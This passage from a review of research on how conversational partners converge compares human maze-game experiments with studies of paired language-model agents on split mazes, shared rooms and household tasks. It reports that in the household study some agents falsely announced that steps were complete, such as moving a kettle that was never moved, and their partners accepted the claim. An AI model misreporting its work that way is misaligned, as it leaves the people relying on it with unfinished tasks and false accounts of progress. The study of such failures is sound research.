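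Together, the two experiments suggest that dealing with trouble helps when the partners differ and hinders them when they don't. This interpretation is reasonable, but a theory that can explain either an increase or a decrease in abstract descriptions must predict which will occur. One test would have the software infer each player's way of counting from their moves, then insert the same question either when the partners' methods differ or when they agree. If the repair-based account is right, the question should help only when the methods differ.

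Mills and Redeker instead changed messages that players had corrected before sending. If a player typed "On the top square" and changed "square" to "row", the partner saw both versions joined by something like "umm I meant". In Groningen, 33 pairs played with this change and 24 without it, with up to five minutes for each of 12 mazes.

The estimated chance that a message contained co-ordinates was 34 per cent with the change (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 77 per cent) and 2 per cent without it (0 to 18 per cent). Both estimates are very uncertain. The pairs with the change also sent more messages and were less likely to finish a maze, so using co-ordinates does not guarantee better performance.

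Some of the deleted text could have helped partners see how the other person was counting. In one message, for instance, a player first counted from the left and then changed this to the right. But many of the edits only corrected typing errors, and showing them made the messages harder to read. Partners may also have explained more because they thought the other person was struggling. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

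It also found no difference in how often partners matched, but its measure was unlikely to detect one. Two descriptions counted as a match if both used co-ordinates or neither did, so a shape description followed by a path description counted as a match.

### Do people repeat each other's grammar?

The maze experiments test whether repair changes a pair's scheme. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) tested whether people in everyday conversation copy each other's grammar as much as the interactive alignment model predicts. They used two collections of British conversations. One had 6,616 turns by 92 people, with grammar marked by hand, and the other had 95,169 turns by 2,020 people, with grammar analysed by computer.

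They compared each turn with the partner's previous five and measured their shared grammatical structure on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a word-for-word repeat). Any two English sentences are likely to share some structure, so to estimate how much overlap would occur by chance, they built artificial conversations, similar to pseudo-dyads. Each kept one person's real turns in their original order but replaced the partner's turns with random ones from elsewhere in the collection.

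Repeated words create another problem, because a speaker who reuses a verb will often reuse the grammar that goes with it. After Healey and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, people's grammar overlapped less with their partner's last turn in the real conversations than in the artificial ones. The gap was 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger one. From the third turn back, the overlap was close to chance in both collections. People did not repeat their own grammar more than chance either.

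These gaps are small, but priming should have produced gaps in the opposite direction, with the largest immediately after the partner spoke. Healey and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people in conversation reuse a partner's words in new constructions to disagree, elaborate or ask something. For example, when one speaker mentioned that it was Eileen's anniversary, the other replied "Oh bugger Eileen!"

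Pickering and Garrod gave a partial answer in a note to their 2004 article, where they say that agreement about the situation normally overrides matching at lower levels. Suppose a maze has five rows and Anna calls the second one from the top "second row". If Ben wants to refer to the second row from the bottom, he should say "fourth row". Repeating Anna's "second" would match her words but mislead her. This explains why partners sometimes choose different words, but it does not explain the 2014 result, because "fourth row" has the same grammar as "second row".

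A defender of the model could make a better case against the adjustment for shared words. If matching words lead to matching grammar, as percolation implies, then removing the influence of words also removes some of the copying that the model predicts. The artificial conversations may not be a fair baseline either. A real question usually gets an answer, which often has a different form, whereas a random turn may be another question. Such differences could hide the effect of priming in real conversation. Healey and colleagues do not deny that priming occurs in the laboratory, but they argue that the demands of responding to a partner normally outweigh it.

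The type of conversation also seems to matter. Healey and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more grammatical repetition than expected by chance when people described routes to each other, but less than expected by chance when they chatted by telephone. The maze game is more like the route descriptions. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) reports that partners in recorded telephone conversations grew less alike in their use of function words, such as "the" and "of". It also cites research in which people solving problems together matched each other less in words and grammar over time, but more in meaning.

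### What priming and repair each explain

Priming explains early matching well. Maze players often answer in the scheme they have just heard even when nothing has gone wrong, which the repair-based account does little to explain. Priming may not even require taking part in the conversation. In *Is language processing different in dialogue?* (2004), Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar report that listeners who believed they were only overhearing a speaker matched that speaker's meanings as closely as listeners who believed they were being addressed.

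The move to abstract schemes is harder to explain by priming. The repair-based account explains it better, but not completely. A question like "third from which side?" can reveal that two people count differently, but it does not explain why either of them tried counting rows and columns. Mills and Redeker found that pairs who saw each other's corrections did not start using co-ordinates significantly earlier than the other pairs, but used them more. Repair may therefore do less to produce a new scheme than to keep one in use once somebody has tried it. Players may first try co-ordinates as a short cut, as Anderson suggested.

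The two sides now agree more than they did in 2004 about how partners recover from trouble. In the revised alignment model, partners notice a mismatch and correct it, much as Healey and Mills describe. But they learn from monitoring only that something is wrong, so they still have to choose whether to reword the description, go back to a shape they can both see, or work out how each of them is counting. Either of the first two may be enough to finish the current move, but only the third will make their co-ordinates safe to use in the next maze.

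## Two language models solving a maze that neither sees whole

People who play the maze game settle on a way to describe positions by repeatedly trying descriptions and fixing the ones that fail. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) adapted the game in *The Collaboration Gap* to test how well pairs of language-model agents cooperate when nobody tells them how to describe a maze.

Their mazes are grids of text characters, six boxes by six in the main experiments. A full stop marks an open box and a hash marks a wall. About 30 per cent of the boxes are walls. Each agent gets a copy of the same maze with about half the boxes hidden by question marks, but together the two copies show the whole maze. A typical route from start to goal takes seven to nine steps.

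The agents move through the maze together, one box at a time, and a move takes effect as soon as both agree to it. A step into a wall ends the game. They have up to 50 turns and can write in any format, but they must use a set word to announce that they have reached the goal. Each agent sees its own map, the rules and the conversation so far. The instructions also tell the agents to hurry because the game is timed and will go on a leaderboard. This may discourage the careful checking the task requires.

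Another model, gpt-4.1, reads each finished conversation and lists the moves the agents agreed on. Davidson and colleagues then check the list against the maze under many numbering schemes and keep the best result, so a pair isn't penalised for counting from the bottom left. This only shows that the agreed moves can be read as a correct route, and the two agents may still have read them differently.

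### One model with both halves

A pair could fail simply because the model is bad at mazes or because combining two half-maps is hard. Davidson and colleagues therefore tested each model alone, first with the whole maze and then with both half-maps, which it had to combine. In the second test, the model had the same information as a pair but didn't need a conversation to get it.

The score for a game measures how much of the distance to the goal the agents covered. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. Reaching the goal gives 1, and making no progress gives 0. On an eight-step route, a pair that stops two steps short gets (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75, and a pair that ends up ten steps away gets −0.25. Detours don't lower the score. In one game, two copies of claude-opus-4.1 visited almost every open box on the way to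 the goal.

About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when shown the whole map. About a third of the models did significantly worse when given the map as two halves. Almost all of them did even worse when paired with a copy of themselves, and this further drop is the collaboration gap. The table gives results for some of these pairs.

| Model | Mean score with a copy | Mazes completed |
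|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.86 | 67% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.36 | 4% |

The mean scores overstate how well the weaker models did. A score of 0.39 corresponds to about three steps of an eight-step route, and pairs of gpt-4.1-mini almost never finished. Because the start is at the top left and the goal is usually near the bottom right, agents may get some of their score just by moving down and right. Davidson and colleagues did not measure this effect by testing an agent alone with only one half-map.

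The solo test is also easier for a reason unrelated to conversation: a solo model can review and correct its whole route after writing it out, while a pair cannot take back a move. This may explain some of the gap. Conversation length is a less likely cause, since most conversations ended within 20 to 40 fairly short messages and failed games rarely reached the 50-turn limit.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports scores for a similar comparison on eleven models. A single agent with both partial views scored 0.026 to 0.048 below its score with the full problem. When two copies had to work together, every model's score dropped further, by three to ten times as much. So most of the loss appeared only when the information was split between two agents.

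Davidson and colleagues found that the gap was especially large for distilled models, small models trained to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. Paired with a copy of itself, gpt-5 scored 0.99, while its distilled relative gpt-5-nano scored 0.38. They suggest that distillation may lose some of the ability to collaborate, but distilled models are also smaller, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Another distilled model, gpt-5-mini, still scored 0.86. The small model grok-3-mini, which its developer reportedly did not distil, did far better than the full grok-3.

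### The model that lost almost nothing

Gpt-5 was the clear exception to the gap. It solved mazes of up to 12 by 12 perfectly when working alone, even from two half-maps. When it worked with a copy of itself, its performance barely dropped on 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 mazes, where the other four strong models that Davidson and colleagues tested got considerably worse. Its few recorded failures on the 6 by 6 mazes were grading errors.

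These errors arose because the automatic check did not recognise the agents' notation, so it marked correct routes as failures. In the example that Davidson and colleagues give, gpt-5 opens by defining "r1c2" as row 1, column 2, with r1c1 at the top left, and its copy replies in the same notation. These labels were safer for the agents than the usual pair of numbers, because they show which number is the row and which is the column.

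Of these models, gpt-5 was also the best at solving large mazes alone, so one good notation does not fully explain its result. Its success shows that the rules allow near-perfect collaboration, so the task does not make the gap in other models inevitable.

### When (1,2) means two different boxes

Two copies of grok-3 had trouble because they wrote positions as plain pairs of numbers, with the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5). The first agent put the row first when it listed its map but did not say so, and the second put the column first. The table shows what each could see next to the start.

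| Box | First agent's map | First agent's label | Second agent's map | Second agent's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | Open | (1,2) | Hidden | (2,1) |
| Below the start | Hidden | (2,1) | Wall | (1,2) |

The first agent reported that (1,2) was open and suggested moving right to it. It also reported that (2,1) was open, which was a mistake because its map did not show that box. The second agent correctly replied that there was a wall at (1,2), but this wall was below the start. It then refused to move "right to (1,2)" because of the wall and proposed moving "down to (2,1)", which the first agent had called clear.

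The second agent had therefore put the column first when it listed its map and the row first when it chose a move. Aileen Clark's 8-year-old made a similar mistake, numbering the rows in one direction when listening and in the other when speaking. The first agent apologised for its suggestion, accepted that (1,2) was a wall even though its own map showed a path there, and agreed to go down. The open box was on the right, so the move they had agreed on led into the wall.

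Comparing start and goal positions could not have revealed the mismatch, because (1,1) and (5,5) mean the same boxes in either coordinate order. The contradiction over (1,2) was a much better clue. Two copies of one maze cannot show both a path and a wall in the same box, so either an agent had misread its map or the labels did not match. The first agent could have settled this by asking, "Do you mean the box to the right of the start, or the one below it?" Instead, it applied a rule that a wall on either map blocks the way, which is sensible only if both agents are talking about the same box.

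Both agents were running on grok-3, so identical training did not guarantee a common scheme. In a sample of 2,628 games, the odds of any disagreement were 40 per cent lower when both agents ran the same model than when they ran different ones. But when same-model pairs did disagree, they were about as likely as mixed pairs to disagree about strategy or what their words meant.

Other agents handled contradictions better. In one game, grok-3-mini proposed a move to (2,2), and gemini-2.5-flash objected that its own map showed a wall there. Grok-3-mini replied that the map gemini had shared earlier listed (2,2) as open. Gemini checked and said it had misread its map. The written record gave them a shared basis for settling the disagreement, because either agent could look up what the other had reported.

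In another game, gemini-2.5-flash wrongly reported that a box was open, while gpt-4.1 correctly reported a wall there. Gemini asked its partner to check again. Gpt-4.1 confirmed the wall but treated the box as uncertain and suggested avoiding it until it was clear which map was right. Avoiding the box was safe for the moment but did not explain why the maps conflicted.

A pair that never disagrees may be failing to detect its problems. Games opened by weak models had somewhat fewer disagreements than those opened by medium-strength models, though the difference could be due to chance. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the weaker models are more compliant. The same ambiguity arose when the Glasgow children accepted vague descriptions.

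### What the first message contains

Davidson and colleagues compare two opening messages to illustrate why models that can each solve mazes alone perform differently in pairs. The first is from o3, which scored 0.88 when paired with a copy of itself. In it, o3 states that row 0, column 0 is the top left, lists all 36 boxes with their contents, and says that the agents will write the row before the column. It also asks what the hidden boxes contain, starting with the two next to the start, and where its partner is.

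The other is from gpt-4.1-mini, whose copies scored 0.39. The model explains the symbols for the start, the goal and the hidden boxes, says it can move right to an open box or down to a hidden one, and asks what its partner can see around the start. It gives no way of naming a box, so after a few moves the agents will have to keep track of their position from words like "right" and "down". Davidson and colleagues noticed that many small models talked this way and never shared their maps.

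These are single examples, but mixed pairs test more broadly whether the opening matters. Each pair has the same two models in both columns below, so any difference between the columns must come from which model writes first, or from chance.

| Pair | Score when the first-named model opens | Score when the second-named model opens |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| grok-3-mini and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.42 |
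| gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| o3 and gpt-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The first three pairs did better when the conversation was opened by the model that does better with its own copy. When o3 opened, it and gpt-4.1-mini completed 52 per cent of their mazes, compared with 31 per cent when o3 answered. The last two pairs didn't follow this pattern. The order made no difference to o3 and gpt-4.1, and gemini-2.5-pro may have done better as the second speaker, although that difference is within the margin of error. Davidson and colleagues observed that gemini-2.5-pro often wrote short messages, which worked with its own copy but caused difficulties with weaker partners. If that explains its result, the effect of speaking order depends on how much the opening message settles, and a capable model does not always write the most helpful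 one.

### Following the first speaker's style

As the second speaker, o3 could in principle make up for gpt-4.1-mini's vague opening by replying with a full map and a numbering scheme, as it does when it goes first. In the example that Davidson and colleagues print, gpt-4.1-mini opens by suggesting a move to the right to reveal more of the maze. O3 agrees, introduces a row-and-column scheme to give the new position, describes a few nearby boxes and proposes another move to the right, but it never sends its whole map or asks for its partner's.

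o3 also influenced gpt-4.1-mini. When o3 opened with a full map, gpt-4.1-mini answered in o3's coordinates and reported the contents of particular boxes, which it had not done in its own opening.

This resembles the maze players' output/input co-ordination, but besides a scheme, the agents here also seem to copy how much their partner reports and how far ahead their partner plans. Message lengths are consistent with this, since agents on average adjusted theirs towards their partner's.

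Imitation is not the only explanation for o3's reply. GPT-4.1-mini had asked a short question, whether to move right, and it is normal in conversation to answer a short question briefly. o3 had also been told to hurry, which gave it another reason to keep the game moving. Either way, o3 followed the plan its partner opened with, though its own usual opening would probably have worked better.

### A strong model for the opening only

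If the first message matters so much, a strong model might help even if it writes only that message. Davidson and colleagues tested this with what they call relay inference. They had o3 start a game with a weaker model, either gpt-4.1-mini or gemini-2.5-flash-lite. After two, four, six or eight turns, they replaced o3 with another copy of the weaker model, which finished the game.

When the handover came after two turns, o3 had written only the opening message, but that message substantially raised the weaker models' scores. O3 had seen only half the maze at that point, so it could not have passed on a complete solution.

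Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) also tried the reverse, with two copies of the weaker model playing the first few turns before o3 replaced one of them. The later o3 joined, the less it helped, and in the first version of the paper they reported that it struggled to rescue a game after four turns. They attribute this to o3 imitating the conversational style that the weaker agents had already set.

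Late rescue might fail for a simpler reason. A step into a wall ends the game, so some of the weaker pairs may already have lost before o3 took over. Handing o3 only the games with no illegal moves so far could separate the two explanations.

The benefit of o3's opening also has two possible sources. The message sets up a way of naming boxes, and it gives the partner half the map in a form it can use straight away. Davidson and colleagues emphasise the naming system, and argue that the weaker model has little left to do except follow instructions. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving some pairs only the numbering scheme and others only a list of the boxes. Still, relay inference is better evidence than the comparison of opening messages, because the experimenters controlled who wrote the opening.

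### Scoring the effort to establish common ground

Davidson and colleagues also looked for a link between grounding and success in a larger sample. They took about 50 games from each of 53 pairings of 13 models and had language models label what the agents did. Each agent earned one point for aligning with its partner on the start and goal, one for sharing its map, and one for trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points if they merged the maps at the outset, or one if they did it gradually. The grounding score is the total divided by the maximum of eight.

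Suppose two agents, Anna and Ben, agree on the start and goal (two points) and both share their maps (two points). Only Anna tries to merge the maps (one point), and she does it gradually (one point). Their score is 6/8, or 0.75.

The average grounding score of a pairing correlated with its average outcome (*r* = 0.69). Games in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead, which Davidson and colleagues call a global strategy, had an average outcome of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for games with only local planning. Perhaps grounding helps by making global planning possible, since an agent cannot sensibly plan a long route through boxes it knows nothing about.

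A mediation analysis estimates how much of a relationship could run through an intermediate step like this. It fits two equations:

planning = *a* × grounding + controls

outcome = *c′* × grounding + *b* × planning + controls

The controls include the models' developers and general strength, the difficulty of the maze and the length of the messages. Going from no grounding to full grounding is associated with a 69-point rise in the percentage of games with global planning (*a* = 0.69), and global planning is associated with an outcome 0.17 higher (*b*). The product of these two estimates, about 0.12, is the part of the relationship that runs through planning. Adding the 0.19 that does not (*c′*) gives a total of about 0.30, so planning accounts for 38 per cent of the relationship.

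In a second version of the analysis, the benefit of global planning was allowed to vary with the grounding score. The estimated benefit was about −0.04 + 0.28 × grounding, which is close to zero with no grounding, 0.10 at a score of 0.5, and 0.24 with full grounding. This makes sense, since the quality of a long plan depends on the accuracy of the map it is based on.

But none of this proves that grounding causes success, because the experimenters observed how much each pair grounded rather than assigning it. Stronger models may both share their maps more often and solve mazes better, without either causing the other. The analysis controls for strength only coarsely, by sorting models into three groups. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a single unmeasured factor with moderate influence could weaken the path through planning.

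Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Poor grounding could make a pair fail, but early failure could also lower the grounding score, because a pair that steps into a wall on its second move has had little chance to merge maps or plan ahead.

The labels are uncertain as well. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis with labels from gemini-2.5-flash, the path through planning was still statistically significant but fell to about 0.04, roughly a third of the original estimate. The labelling models also read whole conversations, so a successful ending may have made them more likely to label the agents as having merged their maps.

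The score measures effort at grounding, not whether the partners understand each other, so it also leaves out whether they agree on how to read a coordinate. The two copies of grok-3 stated the same start and goal, shared their maps and immediately tried to combine them. Under the scoring rules they could earn all eight points, even though they used (1,2) for different boxes and agreed to walk into a wall.

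### Newer models with shorter memories

The 32 models all date from 2025 or earlier. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-5, gpt-4.1-mini and two newer small models, gpt-5.4-nano and gpt-5.4-mini, on the same kind of 6 by 6 maze. Working alone with the whole maze in view, gpt-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes. In pairs that could exchange full messages, as in the original task, gpt-5.4-nano and gpt-4.1-mini almost never succeeded.

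Shi and colleagues changed the task in ways that make conversation much less useful, which may explain why a newer model appears to do no better than gpt-4.1-mini did in 2025. The agents exchange four messages before each move, but each agent sees only its own map, the moves so far and its partner's latest message. If Anna sends Ben her whole map and he replies with a question, he can no longer see the map when he writes his next message. When grok-3-mini corrected gemini, it looked up what gemini had reported earlier. Agents in this version cannot do that, so it is very hard for them to build up common ground.

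The scoring is also harsher, because a game counts only if every move is right. The shortest possible route between opposite corners of a 6 by 6 maze takes ten moves. If each move had an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, a pair would complete a ten-move maze about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). Agents can therefore choose correctly most of the time and still have a success rate near zero. Under the same assumption, a model that completes 85 per cent of such mazes alone is right on about 98 per cent of its moves.

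Shi and colleagues found that agents did better when they sent only their estimated probabilities for the four possible moves, after a small trained program had corrected the estimates. Part of that improvement may have little to do with communication, because the correct move in these mazes was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For gpt-5.4-nano, the trained program worked about as well as a simple rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even choice between down and right. The same bias towards the bottom-right corner is a reason to be careful with partial credit in the original benchmark.

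### How this differs from the 1987 game

Garrod and Anderson's players saw a picture of the maze, and many used rows or co-ordinates only after trying shapes and routes. Agents receive the maze as rows of text characters, and the stronger ones number the boxes in their first message. Starting with co-ordinates immediately risks a hidden mismatch with a partner they have never dealt with. o3 and gpt-5 reduce this risk by spelling out the scheme, but the copies of grok-3 did not.

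The agents also have less reason to keep exchanging descriptions. The 1987 players moved separate markers and had to keep telling each other where they were, while the agents share one position and a map that never changes. If each agent sends a complete and accurate map of what it sees, using the same scheme, either can work out the whole route, and later messages only need to confirm moves. The hard part for the agents is merging two sets of facts, which the human players didn't have to do because both could see the maze's layout.

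No people played the agents' version of the maze task. The collaboration gap compares how a model does in a pair with how it does alone, so it does not show whether agents collaborate worse than people would with the same half-maps and instruction to hurry. The results also cannot be compared directly with Garrod and Anderson's, because Davidson and colleagues measured success, while Garrod and Anderson measured how closely partners' descriptions matched.

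Each pair of agents also played only once, so the results cannot show whether agents grow more alike from one game to the next, as the human pairs did. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the same two agents a second maze along with the record of their first conversation.

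## Language models with different views of the same rooms and maps

In the split maze, agents that agreed on a numbering scheme could fit their half-maps together because both maps had the same grid and faced the same way. Two people standing in different parts of a room have no such grid. They see some of the same furniture from different sides and have to work out which objects they both see before they can piece together the rest.

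### One room from two viewpoints

*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces COSMIC, a benchmark built around this problem. It has 899 computer-generated rooms, with two pictures of each from different positions. One agent, the Answerer, gets the first picture and a multiple-choice question. The other, the Helper, gets the second picture and a description of the task, but not the question. They take turns writing for up to ten rounds, and the Answerer can stop early. Both agents run on the same model and can reread the whole conversation.

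The 1,250 questions fall equally into five tasks.

| Task | What the Answerer has to decide |
|---|---|
| Shared objects | Which of four objects both agents can see |
| Counting | How many of one kind of object the room contains |
| Distance | Which of four objects is nearest to, or farthest from, a target |
| Direction | Where an object that only the Helper can see lies from the Answerer's viewpoint |
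| Map | Whether a plan of the room from above is correct |

The counting task depends on recognising shared objects. If Anna sees two shelves and Ben sees three, and one shelf is in both pictures, the room has 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 shelves. One wrong option is usually the plain sum, 5, to catch pairs who count the shared shelf twice.

For the direction task, the Answerer also has to know which way the Helper is facing. Suppose Anna and Ben face each other with a sofa between them, and Ben says the desk is to the left of the sofa. From Anna's side it is to the right. If she takes "left" as her own left, she will get the answer wrong even though Ben's description was accurate.

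Pairs of university students answered 250 of the questions and got 95 per cent right. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro with its thinking mode on, got 72 per cent. It scored 92 per cent on shared objects (on the full benchmark) but only 46 per cent on directions, where guessing would give 25 per cent. On the map task, even the best models scored close to the 50 per cent that guessing gives, while people got 94 per cent.

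Thinking before each message helped on only some tasks. It raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 78 to 87 per cent on shared objects and from 77 to 88 per cent on distance, and GPT-5.2 improved more on both. Neither model improved on directions or maps.

Sikarwar and colleagues also gave both pictures to a single agent, which removed the need to communicate. Gemini-3-Flash scored 78 per cent alone and 68 in a pair, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65 alone and 53 in a pair. Having to communicate thus lowered these models' scores by 10 to 12 points. But even alone, Gemini-3-Flash was about 17 points behind the human pairs, so weak spatial reasoning probably accounts for more of its gap than conversation does. Nobody tested one person with both pictures, but human pairs scored 95 per cent, so conversation can't have lowered their score by more than about five points.

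To see what went wrong, the researchers read 150 of Gemini-3-Pro's failed conversations. About 46 per cent of the errors were mistakes about whether the agents were describing the same object. In one case, both agents were looking at the same white cabinet, but they treated it as two because one decided that its cabinet did not match the partner's description. In other cases, agents treated two objects as one. Another 34 per cent of the errors concerned layout or viewpoint, and these dominated the direction and map tasks. In the remaining 20 per cent, agents misperceived an object or its properties.

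### Two conversations about furniture

In the human conversation that Sikarwar and colleagues use as their main example, the partners first establish that they can both see the sofa and a peach window. They then use these as fixed points and exchange only the details that narrow down the answer. In the model conversation used for comparison, the agents keep bringing up more furniture, including a white couch, a black desk, a white desk and a television, but never choose anything to measure from.

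In a second conversation between two copies of Gemini-3-Pro, an early mistake went uncorrected despite much sound reasoning. The agents apparently had to find which of four objects, including a black desk, was nearest to a target. The room had two black desks. The Answerer mentioned only the one "next to a window with white blinds" and missed the one in the question, which was near a window with brown curtains.

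The agents then correctly worked out that they were looking from opposite walls. The Helper ruled out two options as too far away, although it couldn't see one of them. That left the desk and a window with orange shutters. The agents chose the desk, reasoning that a lamp stood between it and the target, while a wider pink cabinet stood between the window and the target. Their comparison was sensible but was about the wrong desk. If either agent had asked which window the desk in the question was near, they could have found the mistake.

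People also used fewer words, about 200 per conversation compared with an average of 438 for the models. They named many objects in their first turn and far fewer afterwards, whereas the Gemini models kept introducing new ones. Across models, length and accuracy were not reliably related, so we can't conclude that shorter messages would make the models more accurate. People may stop naming new objects sooner because they understand the room sooner.

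The largest difference was in repair. When a conversation had gone wrong, human pairs recovered 79 per cent of the time, Gemini-3-Pro 28 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B 8 per cent. Another Gemini model judged recovery from each conversation and the correct answer. Its instructions defined an unrepaired conversation largely as one in which the agents' errors led them to a wrong answer. Conversations that end in a correct answer will therefore seldom count as unrepaired, so the repair rate partly measures accuracy again.

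### What an agent has seen and what it has heard about

The COSMIC agents only had to answer a question. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) gave pairs of agents household jobs in a simulator, where acting on a misunderstanding wastes time. One agent controlled a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. Both could move things, but only the humanoid could clean, fill, pour or switch anything on. They started in different rooms, and each kept a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it had found.

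Some pairs could not send messages. Others could, but each message took the place of an action. In a third arrangement, an agent could send a message along with an action.

The study measures alignment by comparing two sets for each agent. The observed set contains everything the agent has seen. The believed set contains everything in the observed set plus everything that the partner's messages have named. ("Believed" is a loose term here, since an agent may ignore what it reads.) The overlap between two sets is the number of things in both divided by the number in at least one:

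overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Suppose two agents, Anna and Ben, are in a small house. Both have seen the kitchen, the counter and the kettle. Anna has also seen a cup, and Ben has also seen a lamp.

| | Anna's set | Ben's set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | kitchen, counter, kettle, cup | kitchen, counter, kettle, lamp | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Believed, after Anna tells Ben about the cup | no change | adds cup | 4/5 = 0.80 |
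| Believed, after Anna also suggests putting the backpack and the book on the shelf | no change | adds backpack, book, shelf | 4/8 = 0.50 |

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür subtract the observed overlap from the believed overlap to estimate what talking has added. After Anna's message about the cup, the difference is 0.20. It falls to −0.10 after she mentions a backpack, a book and a shelf, which neither agent has seen. A second version of the measure ignores things neither agent has seen, which brings the difference back to 0.20.

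The overlap drops to 0.50 partly because the definition counts only a partner's messages, so Anna's own suggestion adds nothing to her believed set. If her own mentions counted, both agents would have the backpack, the book and the shelf, and the overlap would be 7/8, or 0.88. Anna may also have a good reason to mention things she has not seen. Both agents read the same instructions, and if the job is to put a backpack on a shelf, she can expect to find both somewhere. So a negative difference means that messages have named things the sender had not seen, which does not necessarily mean that the partners disagree.

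### Fewer clashes and fewer finished jobs

The table shows the results when both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A clash occurs when both agents plan at the same time and choose the same action on the same object.

| | Jobs finished | Clashes | Messages per job | Observed overlap | Believed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Messages cost an action | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
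| The same, with encouragement to talk | 47.1% | 0% | 4.2 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Free messages | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| The same, with encouragement to talk | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Talking nearly eliminated clashes in most arrangements, but the agents finished fewer jobs. Two other models showed the same pattern when sending a message used up an action. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success fell by 37 points and its clashes by 60, while Mistral Large's success fell by 5 points and its clashes by 41.

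Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say they compared the same 80 jobs under all five arrangements, but most of these success rates are impossible with 80 jobs. For example, 70.6 per cent of 80 is 56.5. All five rates are possible with 51 jobs. Unless the rates are averages over several runs, the comparison may have used fewer than 80 jobs.

Agents can avoid clashes without knowing much about what the other has seen, for example by saying "You find the kettle and I'll find the lamp." The silent agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, so they tended to choose the same thing. This wasted effort, but it also meant that if one agent failed to find the kettle, the other was probably looking for it too. Agents that divide up a job depend on each other's reports. They also explore different places, so a fall in observed overlap is not a problem in itself.

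In one job, the agents had to collect a kettle, a lamp and a backpack in the entryway, then put them all on a dining-room chair. They could send messages without penalty. On the first step, the robot said it had already moved the kettle, while the humanoid said it couldn't find one. A step later, the humanoid confirmed that the kettle was in the entryway. The robot then said it didn't know where the kettle was. The humanoid corrected it, saying that phase was "already complete", and the robot accepted this. After failing to find the lamp and the backpack, they agreed to skip both, and the humanoid finished by saying it was placing the kettle on a chair. They completed none of the job, whereas the silent pair had completed 83 per cent.

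The kettle's move had become part of the agents' common ground, although it never happened. The overlap measures can't detect this because they list only objects, not what happened to them.

Messages could help when they described something real. Another pair had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robot placed the pineapple, told the humanoid which counter it was on, and gave it the exact command for putting the food beside it. This pair finished the job, while the silent pair completed only a third of it.

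Such useful messages were rare. When sending a message used up an action, the agents named things 511 times. In 66 per cent of these cases neither agent had seen the thing, and in only 12 per cent had the sender seen it and the partner not. Talking lowered the believed overlap by 0.15 when the unseen things were counted, but raised it by 0.19 when they were left out.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame invented content for both the lost alignment and the unfinished jobs. The counts alone cannot establish this, because they do not separate inventions from reasonable predictions about what the job will involve. The conversations are better evidence. In several, one agent falsely announced that a phase was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped. Silent agents given the same job kept working and finished it. Blocking any message that reports an action the simulator has no record of would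 test the explanation directly. If false reports are the main problem, the success rate should recover.

Letting agents send messages without using up an action did not help, and they used the extra messages mostly to repeat themselves. When messages used up an action, 35 per cent of the things that the sender had seen and mentioned were new to the partner, compared with 25 per cent when they did not. The second figure is uncertain because the program that counted mentions recognised only the simulator's own labels, such as "toy_food_1", and missed ordinary phrases like "the lamp". In a small check, it found 15 per cent of the references in messages that did not use up an action. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer false reports.

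### On both maps, but not yet shared

The household study adds an object to an agent's believed set as soon as the partner names it, without checking that the agent has matched the name to the right object. The HCRC Map Task, a collection of 128 conversations published in 1991, shows how people can match a name to the wrong thing. One person, the giver, describes a route marked on a map so that the other, the follower, can draw it on a second map. The maps differ in ways that neither person can see. Some landmarks have different names, some appear on only one map, and some appear twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's.

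Suppose the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only the lower one. The giver tells the follower to go to the parked van, meaning the upper one. The follower says "okay" and heads for the lower one. Both have used the same words for a landmark they can see on their own map, as Anna and Ben did with "one-three".

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, used GPT-5 to record what each person took each expression to mean. Of 13,077 expressions, 72.1 per cent were aligned, meaning both people had the same landmark in mind. Another 26.0 per cent were pending because the listener had not yet connected the expression with a landmark, as with "a parked van" in "Do you have a parked van?" Only 1.8 per cent, or 239 expressions, were misunderstandings like the one about the vans.

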